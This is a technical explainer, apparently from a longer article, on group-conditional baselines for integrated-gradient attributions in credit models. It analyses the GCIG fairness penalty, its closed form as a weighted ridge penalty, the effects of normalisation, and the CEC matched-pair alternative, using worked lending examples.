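| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Debt | 30 | 40 | 50 |

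Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant falls furthest behind on payment history (15 points, against 10 on debt). Compared with all applicants, the largest gap is on debt (20 points, against 18 on payment history), and the commentary permits either answer.

A similar reversal occurs in a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026). The applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53 per cent of the available credit. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who just passed, the delinquency is the main reason for the low score. When the comparison is with those who passed despite similar delinquencies, and who use 27 per cent of their credit on average, the main reason is credit use.

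Merrick and Taly found a smaller change with real loan data. They explained why a model gave a rejected high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28. Income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 after rounding when the borrower was compared with all applicants, and between 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison was with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases.

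Lenders also use references that are not averages. They commonly compare rejected applicants with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every factor, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. The paper suggests that medians would be more reasonable. Using the smallest change that would have led to approval might be more useful to the applicant, but it gives each applicant a different reference, which could be hard to explain to customers.

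Neither of the averages in the commentary depends on the applicant's protected group. Comparing women only with other women would reduce or remove the attributions to features on which women as a group score lower, including proxy features. In April 2026, the CFPB removed Regulation B's disparate-impact test, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) does not list the methods for selecting reasons among the main changes.

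### Averages that describe nobody

A group's average can be a combination of values that no person could have. Suppose 60 per cent of group A own their home, 30 per cent rent and 10 per cent have other arrangements. With one-hot coding, the group's average is 0.6 for owning, 0.3 for renting and 0.1 for other arrangements, but any real person has a 1 for one of these and a 0 for the rest.

This is harmless in a linear model, where the score of the average member equals the average score. But a non-linear model may behave oddly at such a point, because no training example constrains it there. Suppose a model's logit includes the term 10 × owner × renter. The term is 0 for every real applicant, since nobody has a 1 in both columns, but at group A's average it is 10 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.8. For a homeowner, IG with that average as the baseline attributes 0.6 to the owner column and −2.4 to the renter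 column from this term.

If the proportions of owners and renters are reversed in group B, the same homeowner gets attributions of 2.1 and −3.9 when group B's average is the baseline. The two explanations differ by 1.5 in each column because of a term that has never affected anyone's score.

Averages can also be inconsistent with each other when one feature is a ratio of two others. Suppose one applicant has a balance of £100 on a £1,000 limit and another has £9,000 on a £10,000 limit. Their average credit use is 50 per cent, but their average balance of £4,550 and average limit of £5,500 imply 83 per cent. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat balance, limit and credit use as a single block and replace all three together.

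Using real members as baselines instead of their average only partly solves the housing problem. Between a renter and a homeowner, the term's attributions are 5 and −5, because the straight line between them passes through points that are half owner and half renter. Summing the housing columns' attributions gives the correct answer, 0. With group A's average as the baseline, the sum would still be −1.8.

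## How do group-conditional baselines enter a fairness penalty during training?

Developers can also use group averages as baselines during training, as Popoola and Sheppard do in Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), a penalty they proposed in March 2026. At each training step, the software explains every person's score twice, once for each protected group, using the average of the group members who share that person's true label as the baseline. The loss rises when the two explanations differ. Earlier work had already penalised explanations, including for fairness.

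### Earlier penalties on explanations

Drucker and Le Cun penalised large input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty to particular features. An annotator marks the features that should not matter for an example, and training adds the squared gradient for each marked feature to the loss. In one experiment, every image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. Penalising the gradients at the squares overcame the problem.

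A feature that matters can still have a small gradient because of saturation. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) therefore penalises IG attributions rather than gradients. It adds the squared attribution of every identity word to the loss, which pushes those attributions towards 0. Without the penalty, the paper's toxic-comment classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on Wikipedia comments rose slightly, from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent, whereas replacing all identity words with a placeholder lowered it to 93.9 per cent.

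Both penalties need a target for each attribution, usually 0. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Their "attribution prior" can be any differentiable function of the attributions, such as the differences between those of neighbouring pixels. This suits fairness because a lender rarely knows what income's attribution should be, but can still require it to be the same in two situations.

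Attribution-based fairness methods differ in what they compare. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020) builds a penalty from the SHAP values of a second, adversarial model. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each person with the most similar person in the other group and penalises differences between their gradients, because SHAP was too slow to run during training. EDiff (Germino and colleagues, 2025) compares one person's attributions before and after switching the protected attribute.

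In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) present GCIG as the first training method of its kind and write that earlier measures, including EDiff, work only after training. But they also describe a training loss that includes EDiff. GCIG is new because it keeps the person the same and changes only the baseline.

### From group averages to a penalty

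GCIG starts with one average feature vector for each combination of true label y and group g:

$$b_{y,g} = \frac{1}{n_{y,g}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y,\;a_i=g} x_i ,$$

where aᵢ is person i's group and n is the number of people in the combination. Two labels and two groups give four averages.

Training proceeds in minibatches, small random samples of the data that each produce one update of the model. A minibatch may contain only a few people from a given combination, so their average is noisy. Popoola and Sheppard therefore keep a moving average:

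$$b_{y,g} \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,b_{y,g} + \gamma\,\hat b_{y,g},$$

where b̂ is the average in the current minibatch and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, an old estimate of £30,000 for income and a minibatch average of £40,000 give a new estimate of £31,000. Once it settles, such a moving average has about a nineteenth of the variance of a single minibatch's average.

It is not clear why the baselines need a moving average. They are averages of the input data, which don't change during training, so one pass through the training set would give them exactly. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) computes them this way for a later penalty that compares matched people. Computing them once also avoids a gap in the published GCIG algorithm, which divides by the number of people from each combination in the minibatch, even though that number can be zero. If a combination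 makes up 2 per cent of the data, about 27 per cent of minibatches of 64 people contain none of its members, and the software has to skip the update.

For a person with features x and true label y, GCIG then computes one attribution vector per group:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{(g)}(x;y) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\,b_{y,g}).$$

In the earlier example with weights (2, 1), the person with features (3, 1) gets attributions of (2, 2) when the baseline is their own group's average, (2, −1), and (4, 0) when it is the other group's average, (1, 1).

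The next step divides each vector by its length plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), (2, 2) becomes (0.707, 0.707) and (4, 0) becomes (1, 0). The penalty then compares the relative importance of features. Without this step, a model could lower the penalty by shrinking all its weights, which would make every attribution smaller without changing the features' relative importance.

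Normalisation is less helpful for people close to one of the averages. In the example, someone at (2.1, −1) gets attributions of (0.2, 0) from the baseline (2, −1), and someone at (2, −0.9) gets (0, 0.1). These people are nearly identical and their attributions are tiny, but normalisation turns the attributions into (1, 0) and (0, 1).

GCIG measures the disparity between the normalised attributions by their variance across groups. If vⱼ is the variance for feature j, the disparity is

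$$V(x;y) = \sqrt{\sum_j v_j}.$$

With two groups, each feature's variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the groups' values, so V is half the Euclidean distance between the two normalised vectors. In the example, the differences are 0.293 and 0.707, the variances are 0.021 and 0.125, and V is 0.383.

Finally, GCIG averages V over the people with each label and combines the two averages:

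$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCIG}} = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \pi_y\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(X;y)\mid Y=y\big].$$

The weights π can be the labels' shares of the data or 0.5 each. In their minibatch formula, Popoola and Sheppard leave π out and add the two averages, which gives both labels equal weight. In a minibatch of 16 people with a positive label and 48 with a negative one, each positive case then counts three times as much as each negative case. Everyone would count equally if the weights were the labels' shares.

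### Conflicting definitions of the disparity

Popoola and Sheppard describe a different normalisation from the one in their algorithm. They write that they use the L2 norm unless they specify otherwise, but the algorithm divides by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. They also call V the L2 norm of the variances, but their formula takes the square root of the sum of the variances without squaring them first. The survey describes the disparity as proportional to the squared distance. The example gives a different number for each version.

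| Normalisation | Disparity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Root of the summed variances, as in the formula | 0.383 |
| L2 | L2 norm of the variances, as in the description | 0.127 |
| L2 | Sum of the variances, a quarter of the squared distance | 0.146 |
| L1 | Distance between the vectors, as in the algorithm | 0.707 |

Some of these differences only change the penalty's scale, so adjusting its weight can compensate for them. Squaring the distance also changes how the penalty's gradient behaves during training. The gradient of a squared distance is large when the two explanations are far apart and shrinks towards zero as they converge, while the gradient of an unsquared distance stays roughly the same size.

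The choice of norm may matter most. Suppose two explanations each divide their credit equally among k features, with no features in common. After L2 normalisation, the distance between them is always √2, or 1.41. After L1 normalisation it is √(2/k), which is 1.41 for k = 1 but only 0.37 for k = 15. A model trained with the L1 version can therefore reduce the penalty by spreading its attributions over more features, without making the two explanations agree any better. Reproducing the method requires knowing which version the experiments used.

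### One step of FairX training

FairX is the complete training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{ig}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCIG}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{fair}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}} .$$

The prediction loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the true label. The last term penalises unequal outcomes, but Popoola and Sheppard do not give its formula. In their later paper on matched people, they square the gaps in true and false positive rates and add them. They use "soft" rates based on the model's scores because counts of yes-or-no decisions change in jumps and would give training no gradient to follow.

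A single training step goes as follows:

1. The software draws a minibatch and uses it to update the four averages.
2. It computes everyone's logit, the prediction loss and the penalty for unequal outcomes.
3. For each person, it selects the two averages that share the person's true label. It places T points on the line from each average to the person and computes the gradient of the logit at all 2T points.
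4. It turns these gradients into two attribution vectors, normalises them and measures the disparity.
5. It averages the disparities within each label and adds the two averages.
6. It adds up the three terms of the loss, calculates how the total depends on each of the model's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

For the person in the example, lowering the second weight from 1 to 0.9 would reduce the disparity from 0.383 to 0.358. The actual update also depends on everyone else in the minibatch and on the other two terms, which may increase the weight instead.

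Steps 1 and 3 require everyone's group and true label, so the developer must have both for the training data. The finished model computes a score from the features alone, so a lender can use it without knowing an applicant's sex, unless sex is one of the features. By contrast, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, one of the comparison methods in the experiments, applies a different decision threshold to each group and so requires the protected attribute for every decision.

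Measuring GCIG on new applicants is harder than scoring them because the baselines depend on the true label. A lender would have to wait until it knows who repaid, and it never finds out for the applicants it refused.

### Fixed baselines, logits and separate labels

Popoola and Sheppard treat the averages as constants when they differentiate the loss, to prevent the model from lowering the penalty by moving the baselines together instead of changing how it uses the features. This doesn't change the gradient, because the averages are computed from the raw inputs and don't depend on the model's parameters, so the model couldn't move them anyway.

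The precaution would matter if the baselines were averages of a network's internal representations. The network could then map both groups to the same average, and the two explanations would agree automatically. Liu and Avci faced a related choice because word vectors are themselves parameters. They treated the points between baseline and input as constants, partly to preserve IG's axioms and partly because differentiating through them was slow.

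GCIG computes attributions for the logit rather than the probability, to avoid saturation. For logistic regression, this choice makes practically no difference to the penalty, because the two sets of attributions differ by a common factor that normalisation removes. In a neural network, the choice can also change the features' shares of the total attribution, and therefore the penalty.

Comparing groups within each label prevents a difference in repayment rates from looking like a difference in features. Suppose that, among both women and men, debt payments average 20 per cent of income for people who repay and 60 per cent for people who default. If 10 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men default, the overall averages are 24 per cent for women and 32 per cent for men. A penalty based on those overall averages would discourage the model from using debt, even though debt is related to default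 in the same way in both groups. The averages within each label are equal, so a penalty based on them is unaffected by debt. Equalised odds also compares groups within each label, which is why Popoola and Sheppard separate the labels here too.

This protection depends on the labels being right. If past discrimination made some people default who would otherwise have repaid, the averages for each label will reflect that discrimination, and so will the baselines.

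### Differentiating through gradients

Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The GCIG loss contains gradients with respect to the inputs, so training must calculate how these input gradients change with the parameters. For a model f(x) = θx², the input gradient is 2θx, and its derivative with respect to the parameter θ is 2x. For a network, standard software treats the gradient calculation as extra layers and works back through them, which is called double backpropagation.

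Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts the main operations, such as multiplying by a layer's weights. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them for ordinary training and 5L − 2 with a penalty on the gradient at one point. If the penalty applies to the logit and the units are ReLUs, the penalised count falls to 4L − 1. For three layers, the counts are 5, 13 and 11, so explaining the logit also saves some computation.

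GCIG needs gradients at 2T points for each person, and Popoola and Sheppard typically use T = 8 or T = 16. By Etmann's count, each point takes 3L operations in a ReLU network with L layers. With three layers and T = 8, the total is 16 × 9 + 5 = 149 operations, compared with 5 without GCIG, or about 30 times as many. With T = 16, it is about 59 times as many.

Training time should grow less than this, because graphics processors can handle many points at once. Popoola and Sheppard estimate that GCIG makes training about T times slower, or 8 to 16 times. They add that processing all the baselines together makes the overhead independent of the number of groups. This can hold for running time while the processor has spare capacity, but each extra group still adds T gradients per person. For their later penalty, which uses 32 steps, they estimate an overhead of only three to five times with parallel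 processing.

Liu and Avci timed training with a similar penalty that uses one baseline. Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with 10 integration steps and 30 minutes with 50, so each step added about 0.6 minutes. Doubling this for two baselines suggests a slowdown of roughly 10 times for T = 8 and 19 times for T = 16, close to the estimate for GCIG. Their text network was quite different, so the agreement is only a rough check. Even a 19-fold slowdown is manageable for the datasets in the GCIG experiments, the largest of which has 45,211 rows.

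Taking so few steps makes the attributions less accurate, since even 16 is below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. The two lines in GCIG pass through different regions, so their errors may not cancel, and some of the measured disparity may be numerical error.

Erion and colleagues reduce the computation needed to train on attributions by using expected gradients with as few as one random draw per input at each training step. They rely on the errors averaging out over many steps. GCIG could likewise use one random point on each of its two lines, but random errors would make the attributions differ even when the exact ones agree, which would inflate the penalty.

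A further problem with ReLU networks is that the computed derivative of an attribution with respect to a parameter can be wrong however large the number of steps T. For f(x) = min(x, c), with an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and a parameter c between 0 and 2, the exact attribution is c, so its derivative with respect to c is 1. The software, however, adds up gradients that are 1 at points below c and 0 at points above it. A very small change in c doesn't move any point across that boundary, so the computed derivative is 0.

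Etmann shows that, in general, when a penalty applies to the gradient of a ReLU network's logit, the penalty's computed derivative with respect to every bias is zero. The penalty can therefore change the network's weights but cannot directly change its biases, even though the biases help determine where the network bends and so affect the exact attributions. Etmann also shows that the penalty jumps when an input crosses one of these bends, and that averaging over a minibatch smooths the jumps. The bias derivatives remain zero after averaging. A developer could avoid the problem by using smooth units such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU.

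## What does the penalty reduce to in a linear model?

In a linear model, GCIG without its normalisation step penalises the sum of the squared weights, counting each one more heavily the further apart the two groups' averages are on that feature. Popoola and Sheppard state this result in their survey and use it to interpret GCIG. However, the published method includes the normalisation step, which makes the penalty behave quite differently.

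### The closed form

Take the people who share one true label, and let D = b₁ − b₀ be the difference between the two groups' baselines. Write ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature. For a linear model with weights w, the two attributions of a person x differ by

$$w\odot(x-b_0)-w\odot(x-b_1)=w\odot(b_1-b_0)=w\odot D .$$

The person's features cancel, as they do for any two baselines in a linear model. The squared length of the difference is

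$$\lVert w\odot D\rVert^2=\sum_j w_j^2D_j^2 ,$$

and averaging over people doesn't change it.

The survey states this formula without deriving it. Popoola and Sheppard introduced GCIG without a closed form and left its theory to future work. Neither paper gives the formula's implications for fitted weights, error rates or normalised attributions. Both the formula and these implications follow from the definitions with a little algebra.

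In the running example the weights are (2, 1). Suppose the baselines for one label are (0, 0) and (1, −2), so D = (1, −2). A person at (3, 1) gets attributions of (6, 1) and (4, 3) from the two baselines, and a person at (30, 10) gets (60, 10) and (58, 12). The difference is (2, −2) both times, so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 for both people.

The closed form requires the squared distance, whereas the GCIG algorithm uses the unsquared one, which gives √8 here.

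GCIG also combines two labels, each with its own D. With label weights π, the total is still a weighted sum of squared weights:

$$\sum_j q_jw_j^2,\qquad q_j=\sum_y \pi_y D_{y,j}^2 .$$

### A ridge penalty on group differences

Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, which adds a small bias but makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the solution as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X has one row per person, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix, which penalises every squared weight equally.

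GCIG replaces I with a diagonal matrix Q whose entries are the q_j. Suppose a developer minimises the average squared error plus λ times the penalty, and has centred X and y so that the model's constant drops out. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w=(X^{\top}X+n\lambda Q)^{-1}X^{\top}y ,$$

where the number of people, n, appears because the error is an average. So in this case the developer can impose the penalty with one formula, without computing any attributions or differentiating through gradients. GCIG normally uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. That has no such formula, but the penalty on the weights is the same.

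Weighted ridge penalties are standard. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the general solution as an exercise and justifies unequal penalties on the grounds that some covariates matter more than others. It assumes that every weight is penalised, whereas q_j is zero for a feature whose averages are equal in both groups. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) allows zero penalties and uses one for the intercept. Zero penalties have a practical drawback, which is that they can leave GCIG without a unique solution, whereas ordinary ridge always has one. This happens if two features with equal group averages are identical, because nothing determines how to divide the weight between them.

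The effect is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and D is the same for both labels. If ŵ_j is the ordinary least-squares weight and s_j is the feature's standard deviation, then

$$w_j=\frac{\hat w_j}{1+\lambda\,(D_j/s_j)^2}.$$

The shrinkage depends on the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations. At λ = 1, a feature with a gap of half a standard deviation loses 20 per cent of its weight. Popoola and Sheppard build gaps of this size into the proxy features of an artificial dataset in their later paper on matched people. If the groups are the same size, a column that records group membership has a gap of two standard deviations and loses 80 per cent of its weight.

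When features are correlated, some of the weight that the penalty removes from one feature moves to others. Suppose two features have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and least-squares weights of (1, 1), and only the first differs between the groups, with D = (1, 0). At λ = 0.36, the weights become (0.5, 1.4). If the features were uncorrelated, the weights would be (0.74, 1). A developer who wants the model to replace a proxy with a similar feature that doesn't differ between groups would welcome this shift.

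Unlike ordinary ridge, the GCIG penalty doesn't depend on the units of the features. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds divides its weight w_j by 1,000 and multiplies its D_j by 1,000, so w_jD_j stays the same.

*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) also uses ridge for fairness, but it applies the penalty to the effect of the sensitive attributes and sets the penalty's strength to reach the level of fairness the user chooses. GCIG penalises every feature whose average differs between groups, even if the model has no column for the protected attribute.

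Using the unsquared distance gives the same family of models as λ varies, but at different values of λ. The one exception is that a large enough unsquared penalty makes all the penalised weights exactly zero, while the squared penalty only brings them close to zero.

### The gap in mean logits

By completeness, the two attribution vectors sum to f(x) − f(b₀) and f(x) − f(b₁). The entries of their difference therefore sum to

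$$\sum_j w_jD_j=f(b_1)-f(b_0).$$

In a linear model, the logit of a group's average member equals the group's average logit, so this sum is the gap in mean logits between the two groups' members with that label. In a non-linear model, it is only the gap between the logits of their average members. If the penalty is zero, every w_jD_j is zero, and so is the gap.

The penalty can be positive even when the gap is zero. With w = (2, 1) and D = (1, −2), the entrywise products are 2 and −2, which cancel in the sum, so the gap is 0 but the penalty is 8.

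Earlier fairness methods constrain the sum instead of its parts. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) requires equal mean scores among people with a positive label, which for a linear model means w·D = 0. They note that a developer can achieve this by preprocessing the data. In the example, the constraint is w₁ = 2w₂, so the model can use the features only in the combination 2x₁ + x₂, whose average is the same in both groups. The weights (2, 1) satisfy this constraint, but the GCIG penalty would be zero only if both weights were zero.

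Someone who cares about procedural fairness may prefer the stricter penalty, since an advantage on one feature can't offset a disadvantage on another. But this penalty can make outcomes less equal. Suppose least squares gives the weights (2, 1) for two uncorrelated features, each with variance 4, and D = (1, −2) for both labels. The formula for uncorrelated features then gives the following models.

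| λ | Weights | Penalty | Gap in mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | (1.33, 0.33) | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| 20 | (0.33, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The unpenalised model has no gap because its two features offset each other. The penalty shrinks the second weight faster, since the groups differ more on that feature, which creates a gap in favour of group 1. The gap peaks at λ = 2 and then falls as both weights approach zero. FairX's outcome penalty may counteract this gap, but a developer who uses GCIG alone does not have that penalty.

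A small penalty limits the gap. If k features differ between the groups, the gap is at most √k times ‖w ⊙ D‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With 32 such features, the gap can be up to about 5.7 times ‖w ⊙ D‖.

### Equal means, unequal error rates

Closing the gap in mean logits doesn't guarantee equalised odds, because two groups with the same mean can have different shares of people above the approval threshold. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a logit above 0. Among people who repay, the mean logit is 1 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. This can happen in a linear model if a feature has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. If the logits are normally distributed, the lender approves 84 per cent of repayers in group 0 and 69 per cent in group 1, even though the penalty for this label is zero.

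Subtracting 1 from the model's constant lowers both means to 0, and the lender then approves 50 per cent of repayers in each group. The constant cancels in IG, so the attributions don't change and the penalty stays at zero, even though the gap in true positive rates falls from 15 points to none.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that the constant drops out of constraints on mean scores in this way, and show that a classifier can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still be highly unfair. The reason can be seen in how *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives a similar constraint. The paper replaces the yes-or-no decision with a linear function of the score, which eliminates the decision threshold from the constraint.

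Donini and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They prove that the gap in true positive rates is at most the sum of half the gap in mean scores and an error term. The error term is small if each group's average score is close to its average decision, with decisions coded as +1 or −1. In the lending example the error term is 0.47, so the bound allows a gap of up to 47 points when the actual gap is 15. Lohaus and colleagues object that a developer can check the error term only after training, when it is just as easy to measure the true positive rates directly.

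The experimental results are mixed. Donini and colleagues report that their method improved on the state of the art on four of five datasets and was competitive on the fifth. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data and found that tightening a mean-score constraint had almost no effect on the gap in positive decisions. They explain that a flexible model can change a few people's scores greatly, which moves the mean but hardly changes the decisions. The constraint worked better for simpler models.

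Equal means are enough in the special case where the two groups' logit distributions differ only in their means. Closing the gap then makes the distributions identical, so the rates are equal at any threshold.

### What normalisation changes

The survey describes GCIG's normalisation step and a few lines later presents the closed form as still applicable, but it no longer applies after normalisation. The table shows the results for the example, with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, −2).

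| Weights | Person | Squared distance, not normalised | Distance, normalised | Gap in mean logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 8 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (30, 10) | 8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (20, 10) | (3, 1) | 800 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows have the same model, but the normalised distance now depends on the person. Popoola and Sheppard point out in their paper on matched people that the distance between two normalised vectors depends only on the angle between them. In a linear model, the attributions are the vectors from the two baselines to the person, with each coordinate multiplied by its weight. These vectors are nearly parallel for someone far from both baselines. The angle between them is 27 degrees at (3, 1) and 2 degrees at (30, 10). People near the group averages therefore contribute most of the penalty.

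The normalised distance depends on where the baselines are as well as on D. The baselines (1, 1) and (2, −1) from the earlier example have the same D and the same closed form of 8, but the normalised distance at (3, 1) is 0.77 instead of 0.47.

In the third row, all the weights are ten times larger, which raises the closed form by a factor of 100 but leaves the normalised distance practically the same. So the published penalty is not a ridge penalty, because shrinking all the weights together doesn't reduce it. That is an advantage, since *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that an earlier approximation to a fairness constraint led to a solution close to w = 0, which treats everyone alike but is useless. But normalisation also means that the penalty no longer limits the gap in mean logits, since multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies any gap by 10 and leaves the penalty almost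 unchanged.

The last row is the most worrying for a fairness method. The model uses only the first feature, and the groups' averages on that feature differ by 1, so their mean logits differ by 2. The attributions are (6, 0) and (4, 0), but both become (1, 0) after normalisation, so the distance between them is zero despite the gap in logits.

If a model uses a single feature, each normalised attribution is either +1 or −1. The attributions from the two baselines are the same when the person's value lies above both baselines or below both, and differ by 2 when it lies between them. With baselines of 0 and 1 and normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, about 19 per cent of people lie between the baselines, so the average distance is about 0.38. This average is the same for any non-zero weight, so training can't reduce the penalty by making the weight smaller.

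The penalty can be zero for a yes-or-no feature even when the groups' mean logits differ. Suppose 30 per cent of repayers in group 0 and 60 per cent in group 1 live in a certain district, and the model's only feature is living there, with a weight of 2. The baselines are 0.3 and 0.6. Every repayer's value is 0 or 1, so none lies between the baselines and the normalised distance is exactly zero for all of them, although the mean logits differ by 0.6. The distance would still be zero if the shares were 1 and 99 per cent, when the district almost reveals group membership and the mean logits differ by 1.96. The closed form would be 0.36 in the first case and 3.84 in the second.

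This matters in practice because Popoola and Sheppard use one-hot coding for categorical variables in the GCIG experiments, which produces many features of this kind. A useful model will rarely depend on one column alone, so the penalty will rarely be exactly zero. But if a model puts nearly all its weight on one such proxy, the penalty will be close to zero for most people. The outcome penalty in FairX could still penalise the resulting difference in approval rates.

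Adding a harmless feature can raise the normalised penalty. Suppose the baselines are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so only the first feature, the proxy, differs between the groups. For a person at (3, 1), the normalised distance is 0 for a model with weights (1, 0) and 0.14 for one with weights (1, 1). The proxy accounts for a smaller share of the second model's explanation, yet that model gets the larger penalty. The closed form is 1 for both. For someone at (0.5, 1), who lies between the baselines on the proxy, adding the second feature lowers the distance from 2 to 0.89, so the effect on the average depends on the population.

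Dividing by the L1 norm, as the GCIG algorithm does, changes the numbers but not these conclusions. The distance at (3, 1) in the first row of the table becomes 0.40, but multiplying the weights by 10 still has no effect, and models with a single feature behave as before.

### What the formula says about reasoning

The survey concludes from the closed form that GCIG penalises reliance on features whose typical values differ between groups with the same label. It adds that these are the directions that produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification".

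The first claim is correct for the penalty without normalisation, but the district example shows that it does not hold in general for the published penalty.

The second claim doesn't follow for either version. The closed form contains only the weights and the differences between group averages, so it doesn't measure how well a feature predicts the label. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a gap of one standard deviation between groups, and one predicts repayment well while the other barely does. At λ = 1, the penalty halves both weights. Predictive value affects the result only through the prediction loss, which gives the useful feature a larger weight to begin with. The penalty can also be positive even though every linear model here applies the same weights to everyone. In their paper on matched people, Popoola and Sheppard themselves call the term that group-specific baselines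 add to a comparison "spurious", and for a linear model that term is w ⊙ D, up to sign.

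## Does a difference between group baselines reveal unfair reasoning?

A difference alone does not reveal unfair reasoning. Attributions from two group baselines can differ simply because the groups' averages differ, even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. Popoola and Sheppard raise this objection themselves in their May 2026 paper on matched people, which appeared two months after GCIG. The paper proposes another penalty, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), which compares two people using a single baseline.

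### The income example

Popoola and Sheppard give an example with two loan applicants. One earns $60,000 and is in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 and is in a group that averages $55,000. The model gives income the same weight for both. If each applicant's baseline is their group's average, the attributions for income are proportional to 10 and 7. Popoola and Sheppard write that the difference of 3 "arises entirely from the different baselines".

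That is not quite right, because the applicants' incomes differ too:

$$(60-50)-(62-55)=(60-62)+(55-50)=-2+5=3.$$

The incomes contribute −2 and the baselines contribute 5. The baselines contribute more than the whole difference, which strengthens the objection. Separate baselines can also hide a difference in income. If the second applicant earned $65,000, both applicants would be $10,000 above their group's average, and their attributions would match even though their incomes differ by $5,000.

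GCIG computes attributions for the same person with both baselines. For the applicant who earns $60,000, the attributions are proportional to 10 and 5. The income is the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the baselines. In a linear model, before normalisation, GCIG therefore measures only the term that its authors call spurious in comparisons between two people.

This undermines Popoola and Sheppard's reading of the penalty. When they introduced GCIG, they argued that explanations should be similar under both baselines if the model's reasoning doesn't depend on group context, and that a high disparity indicates "group-dependent reasoning". The income model has a single weight and no information about groups, yet its explanations differ between the baselines. Both explanations are correct, and they differ because the applicant is further above one group's average than the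 other's.

The opposite error is also possible. Consider the model

$$f=(1-x_3^2)\,x_1+x_3^2\,x_2,$$

and suppose that x₃ is 0 for everyone in group 0 and either −1 or +1, equally often, in group 1. The model scores group 0 entirely on x₁ and group 1 entirely on x₂, which is a clear double standard. But x₃ averages 0 in both groups. If the groups also have the same averages for x₁ and x₂, the two baselines are identical, so everyone's two explanations are identical and GCIG is zero. The example is artificial, but GCIG can't detect any double standard between groups whose averages are the same.

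### Comparing two people from one baseline

CEC keeps the baseline the same and compares different people. Before training, the software pairs each person with a real member of the other group who has the same true label and the most similar financial features, such as income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Popoola and Sheppard count a feature as financial if it reflects the ability to repay, the law allows lenders to use it, and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Postcodes fail the last condition. The software can leave someone unmatched if nobody is similar enough.

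A simpler approach would be to change only the applicant's recorded race. Popoola and Sheppard reject this because segregation links race to postcode, so the altered record may pair a race and postcode that rarely occur together in the population. They don't claim that the matched person shows what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to the other group.

Choosing the financial features takes judgement, as they acknowledge. Their list for the Adult data includes occupation, although they warn that some occupations are demographically imbalanced. Their list for a German credit dataset includes age, which is itself a protected characteristic under American credit law.

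Both attributions start from the average for the first person's group and label. In the income example this is $50,000, so the attributions are proportional to 10 and 12, and the difference of −2 reflects only the incomes. If u and v are the two people's attribution vectors, the CEC score is

$$\Delta=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

The score is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The training loss is the sum of the prediction loss, an equalised-odds penalty and the mean of the squared scores. Squaring gives large differences more influence.

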